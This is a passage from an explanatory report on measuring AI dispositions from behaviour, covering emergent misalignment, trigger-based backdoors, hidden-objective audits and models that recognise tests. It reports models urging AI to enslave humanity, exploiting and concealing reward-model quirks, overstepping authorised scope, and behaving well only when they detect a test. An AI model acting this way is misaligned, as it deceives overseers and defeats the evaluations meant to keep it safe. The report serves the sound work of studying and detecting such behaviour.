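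Voudouris and colleagues also hold that an investigator can measure a disposition without knowing its mechanism, for example by finding the level of difficulty at which a model starts to fail without knowing why. For behaviour too dangerous to test, they suggest measuring harmless tasks that make the same demands and extrapolating, as engineers estimate the strength of a beam without breaking it. The comparison is a little generous, because engineers know that the same forces act on the beam at low and high loads, whereas Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a theory of which features make tasks hard for language models.

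In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics, each of which grades the demand a question makes on one dimension, from 0 for none to 5 or more. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, five concern fields of knowledge, and two concern other things that make a question harder or easier. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. They used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

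Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand. A model's score on a dimension is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a new question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, one would predict that the model will fail because the question demands more of the second ability than the model has. An overall score can't be used to predict or explain failure on a particular question in this way. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but that figure is the same for the easiest problem and the hardest.

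The extra dimensions address some old difficulties. One grades how unusual a question is, because a common question may have appeared in the model's training data. Another grades volume, meaning how much work a question takes. If a model gets each simple sum right 95% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, so a test that requires all ten will make its arithmetic look much worse than it is.

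A statistical predictor that used these demand levels forecast success on individual questions better than predictors that used the text of the questions directly. Its advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen, which matters most here because a disposition should carry over to new cases. Zhou and colleagues also describe their explanations as causal. Good prediction on new benchmarks makes this more plausible, but they did not raise one demand at a time while holding everything else fixed, so they could still have mistaken the effect of one demand for that of another that usually rises with it.

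Propensities need a different formula, because more of a tendency is not always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, consider a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10, a reckless one takes the long shot, and both get it wrong. For each question there is a band of suitable propensities, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. If θ is the model's propensity, the formula is:

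P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The slope a determines how sharply the probability of success falls at the limits, and is steeper for narrow bands. The constant A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. For the gamble, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put the limits at −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a typical slope, the probability of success is 100% at −1, about 54% at 1, and about 17% at 2. If the upper limit is infinite, the second curve disappears, leaving the standard formula for an ability. The investigator estimates θ by finding the value that makes the model's whole pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

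They tried this on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. For each they wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions, so that failures would reflect the propensity and not a lack of ability. They then instructed twelve models to show each propensity to one of seven degrees, and also tested them with no instruction. In most cases the estimates correlated with the instructed degrees at 0.9 or more, though for one model the correlation on introversion was only 0.12. Without instructions, one Llama model was strongly inclined to take risks.

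Adding propensities to the 18 demand ratings improved predictions slightly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that the AUC usually rose by 0.02 or 0.03 on 360 questions, half of them unanswerable, although their reported averages are just under 0.02. On six ordinary benchmarks, it rose by 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the predictor and by a negligible 0.0015 when it was not. The researchers had openly told the models what tendencies to show. Recovering a known tendency is the right way to check a new instrument, much as laboratories checked the contracture test on people who had survived severe reactions. It does not show that the instrument would detect a tendency nobody had deliberately introduced, or one that appears only under a rare trigger.

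### Content that models produce only on request

A model can have a capability that it hardly ever uses. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) looked for solutions that have no ordinary cause, such as divine intervention or an obstacle that vanishes for no reason. He gave three leading chatbots ten scenarios, each once as a request for a story and once as a request for practical advice, and repeated this five times. None of the 300 outputs contained such a solution, but when he asked directly for examples, the chatbots supplied them in 75 of 90 trials.

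Shigemura concludes that the models suppress what they have learned. In this report's terms, that would mean they have a tendency to write miraculous endings and something masks it. The 75 successes show only that the models can produce such content when asked, as we would expect of a system trained on myths and fairy tales. Most novelists could list a dozen miraculous escapes and have never put one in a book, but we wouldn't say they were suppressing anything.

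To show that a tendency is masked, an investigator would have to remove the mask and see the tendency appear. The investigator could run the same story prompts on a version of the model from before its training in good behaviour, or add a line to the prompts permitting supernatural events. Shigemura mentions the second test but did not try it. Knowing how often human writers end such stories with a miracle would also help. If they do so once in 500 stories, it would not be surprising for a model with no mask to produce 300 stories without one.

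The zero is also less certain than it looks. Shigemura gives an upper limit of 1.2%, close to the 1% from the rule of three, but both figures assume that the 300 outputs were independent trials, when they came from only 20 combinations of scenario and task. If the question is whether a given combination leads to miracles, finding none in 20 is compatible with up to 14% of combinations doing so. Shigemura also classified every output himself, counted doubtful cases as ordinary, and had not planned the direct requests in advance. The study illustrates reasonably well how far ordinary use and ability can differ, but it is very weak evidence of a hidden disposition.

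### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to people who will send billions. The rule of three gives little information about behaviour rare enough to appear only after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that each request would lead to the bad behaviour, rather than recording whether it did. A request that has never produced a dangerous answer may still have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, and an investigator can often calculate that chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

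They then looked at the requests with the highest probabilities of producing the behaviour. If p is the probability for a request, the highest values of −log(−log p) lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. This means that each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by about the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-billion chance (10⁻⁹) of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 requests is a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴).

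| Number of requests | Highest probability for any one request |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

In this made-up case, a developer who ran 1,000 tests would almost certainly see no trouble, but could still predict it at a million. Erik Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, across several kinds of behaviour, including helping with dangerous chemistry and trying to gain power.

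The low probabilities are an early sign, and the method can be used without knowing what produces them. But it works only if requests in real use resemble those in the tests and the risk rises smoothly towards the extremes. If a trigger works like a combination lock, there is no such warning, because requests that almost match it are as harmless as all the others.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

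A model's training history can also be an early sign, though in 2025 it turned out that few people had known how to interpret it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a programmer asks for help and receives code with security holes that nobody mentions. When they then asked it eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were seriously objectionable. Some said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers.

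A model trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did one trained on the same insecure code when the request explained that it was for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore cannot have caused the change, and the apparent purpose of supplying it must matter. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger was present. It misbehaved on the unrelated questions when the trigger was there and hardly at all otherwise. An investigator who did not know the trigger could have tested this model for a long time without finding its hidden disposition.

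The effect has held up, with limits. On a wider set of questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% partly reflects the choice of questions. The effect was also weaker in the open models they tried. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced a stronger effect by training models on other narrow material, such as bad medical advice and reckless financial tips. Up to 40% of answers were objectionable, and the effect appeared even in models with half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. The cause is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to code or to GPT-4o.

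This kind of training is evidence that a model will misbehave elsewhere, but most answers from most of these models were still acceptable, and changing one sentence of explanation in the training examples removed the effect. A developer who knew only the subject of the training data, and not how the examples were framed, could easily make the wrong prediction. The Empiricists had the same problem in judging which fevers were similar.

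### Whether internal evidence settles more

Some researchers think behaviour is a particularly poor guide to language models. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* argues that psychologists can learn a lot from how people perform because they already know which mental processes are plausible and how tiredness or limited memory affects the results. They lack this knowledge about language models, so the same performance fits many different inner processes. Internal evidence can distinguish between some of these processes when behaviour cannot.

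*AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) states a stricter rule, that behaviour provides no evidence of a cognitive capability unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. The rule is meant to stop people from attributing minds too readily, as the crowds around Clever Hans did. But investigators seldom know whether a system has such a feature, and behaviour can still be evidence when they are unsure. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having the feature. If it does, it has a 50% chance of having the capability, and if it doesn't, it cannot have the capability. Suppose also that the behaviour appears in 90% of models with the capability and 30% of those without it. Observing the behaviour then raises the probability of the capability from 10% to 25%, an increase too large to ignore if the capability is dangerous.

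*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* is convincing about how a model does a task, but its argument doesn't show that behaviour is a poor guide to whether a model has a tendency, or how strong that tendency is. Voudouris and colleagues address these last two questions, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Internal evidence also depends on behaviour more than its supporters sometimes acknowledge. Researchers usually label a pattern of activity "deception" because it appears when the model processes or produces deceptive text. If that match holds only in familiar cases, the label may fail in the unfamiliar cases where researchers wanted its help.

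Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared the two kinds of evidence directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. The researchers trained a model to have a secret aim. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to grade a model's answers during training, and such graders have quirks. The researchers gave their model documents listing these quirks, for example that graders give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, and trained it to exploit some of them. It then also exploited others on the list that its training had never rewarded. The researchers also trained it not to admit that it was exploiting the quirks.

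Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the aim.

The exercise established that investigators with enough information can find an aim that the model does not reveal when asked, which nobody had shown so clearly before. It did not establish that internal evidence made the difference. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and they succeeded in large part by searching the data for odd documents, which are evidence of the model's history rather than its internals. There were also only four teams, so if one was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

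*AuditBench*, a larger comparison from 2026, had a rather different result. Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. An AI investigator examined each model with different sets of tools. Some tools analysed the model's internals, and others only helped to generate varied prompts and compare the answers. The internal tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that used only the model's behaviour.

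This counts against any general claim that one has to look inside the model. It is less decisive about what internal evidence could contribute, because Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful clues when tested separately but did not improve the investigator's results. Those results depended on the investigator as well as the tool, and a better investigator might get more from the same clues. Models that had learned the implanted behaviour from documents were also much easier to catch than models that had learned it from demonstrations. If a tendency arose by accident in ordinary training, nobody knows which of these it would resemble.

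Internal evidence is strongest when researchers change something inside a model and observe the effects. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that investigators must disturb the internal pattern they suspect and trace the consequences, because outputs from a sample of conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them. It also warns that pushing a model's activity off course once and seeing it return shows nothing, since any system drifts back when the push stops. Investigators have to sustain the disturbance for a while, release it, and check whether the system settles back into behaviour that suits the situation.

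*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, took a simpler approach to models that had begun to misbehave after narrow training. It identified a pattern of activity that was stronger in these models and also typical of text in the voice of unpleasant characters. Artificially strengthening the pattern made a model misbehave, and weakening it made a misbehaving model behave better, which is much better evidence that the pattern affects behaviour than a correlation would be. The finding also explains why training on bad medical advice and training on insecure code lead to the same result, which behavioural studies could report but not explain. Asking a model a few hundred questions was still an easier way to find out whether it misbehaved.

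### Models that recognise tests

When we infer a disposition from behaviour in a test, we assume that the system would respond the same way elsewhere. A patient's muscle cannot detect that it is being tested, but a language model may respond to signs that it is, since test questions often look artificial. If those signs affect its behaviour, testing for the disposition stops it from showing, just as the reverse-cycle machine makes the live wire dead when a conductor touches it.

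Test recognition can greatly weaken the evidence from tests. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. It will misbehave in only 2% of tests, so it will get through 50 tests without a failure 36% of the time. A model that misbehaved in 10% of tests would do so only about once in 200 attempts, so an investigator who ignored test recognition might wrongly think that 50 tests without a failure had nearly excluded a 10% rate in real tasks.

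There is some evidence that models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, well above chance but below the 0.92 that people achieved. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the early studies of language in apes, objects that saying a model "knows" it is being evaluated, or "pretends", implies beliefs and goals. The experiment only showed that models could sort transcripts when asked to.

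The objection is sound, and the distinction matters in practice. A model might recognise a test only when asked, or recognise it unprompted but behave no differently. Recognising a test damages the evidence only if it changes the model's behaviour, and investigators can check for this by giving the model the same task in versions that seem more and less like a test. They don't have to decide whether it has beliefs. If the behaviour is the same throughout, they have some reason to trust their results, though even their most realistic test may still differ from real use in ways they have not noticed.

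### Acting on behavioural signs

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, but in internal tests the model does not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This behaviour can justify shelving the release even if the developer cannot explain it.

Similarly, a doctor whose patient reacted badly to halothane did not have to know about calcium channels before stopping it. The case for delaying release is stronger because models may recognise tests. That would normally make a model look better than it is, so misconduct that appears anyway is harder to dismiss. Some of the failures could still have other causes, such as instructions that were ambiguous about what the model was allowed to do. But a mistaken release could harm people who had no part in the decision, whereas delaying by mistake costs a company some months of sales.

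Deciding when to release the model is harder. The developer could train it on the kinds of task where it overstepped until it passed the tests. That training might remove the tendency, or it might only teach the model to hold back in situations like those tests, and the improved scores would look the same either way. New tests unlike anything in the retraining would help to distinguish the two, as would a well-tested account of what had changed inside the model, if one were available.
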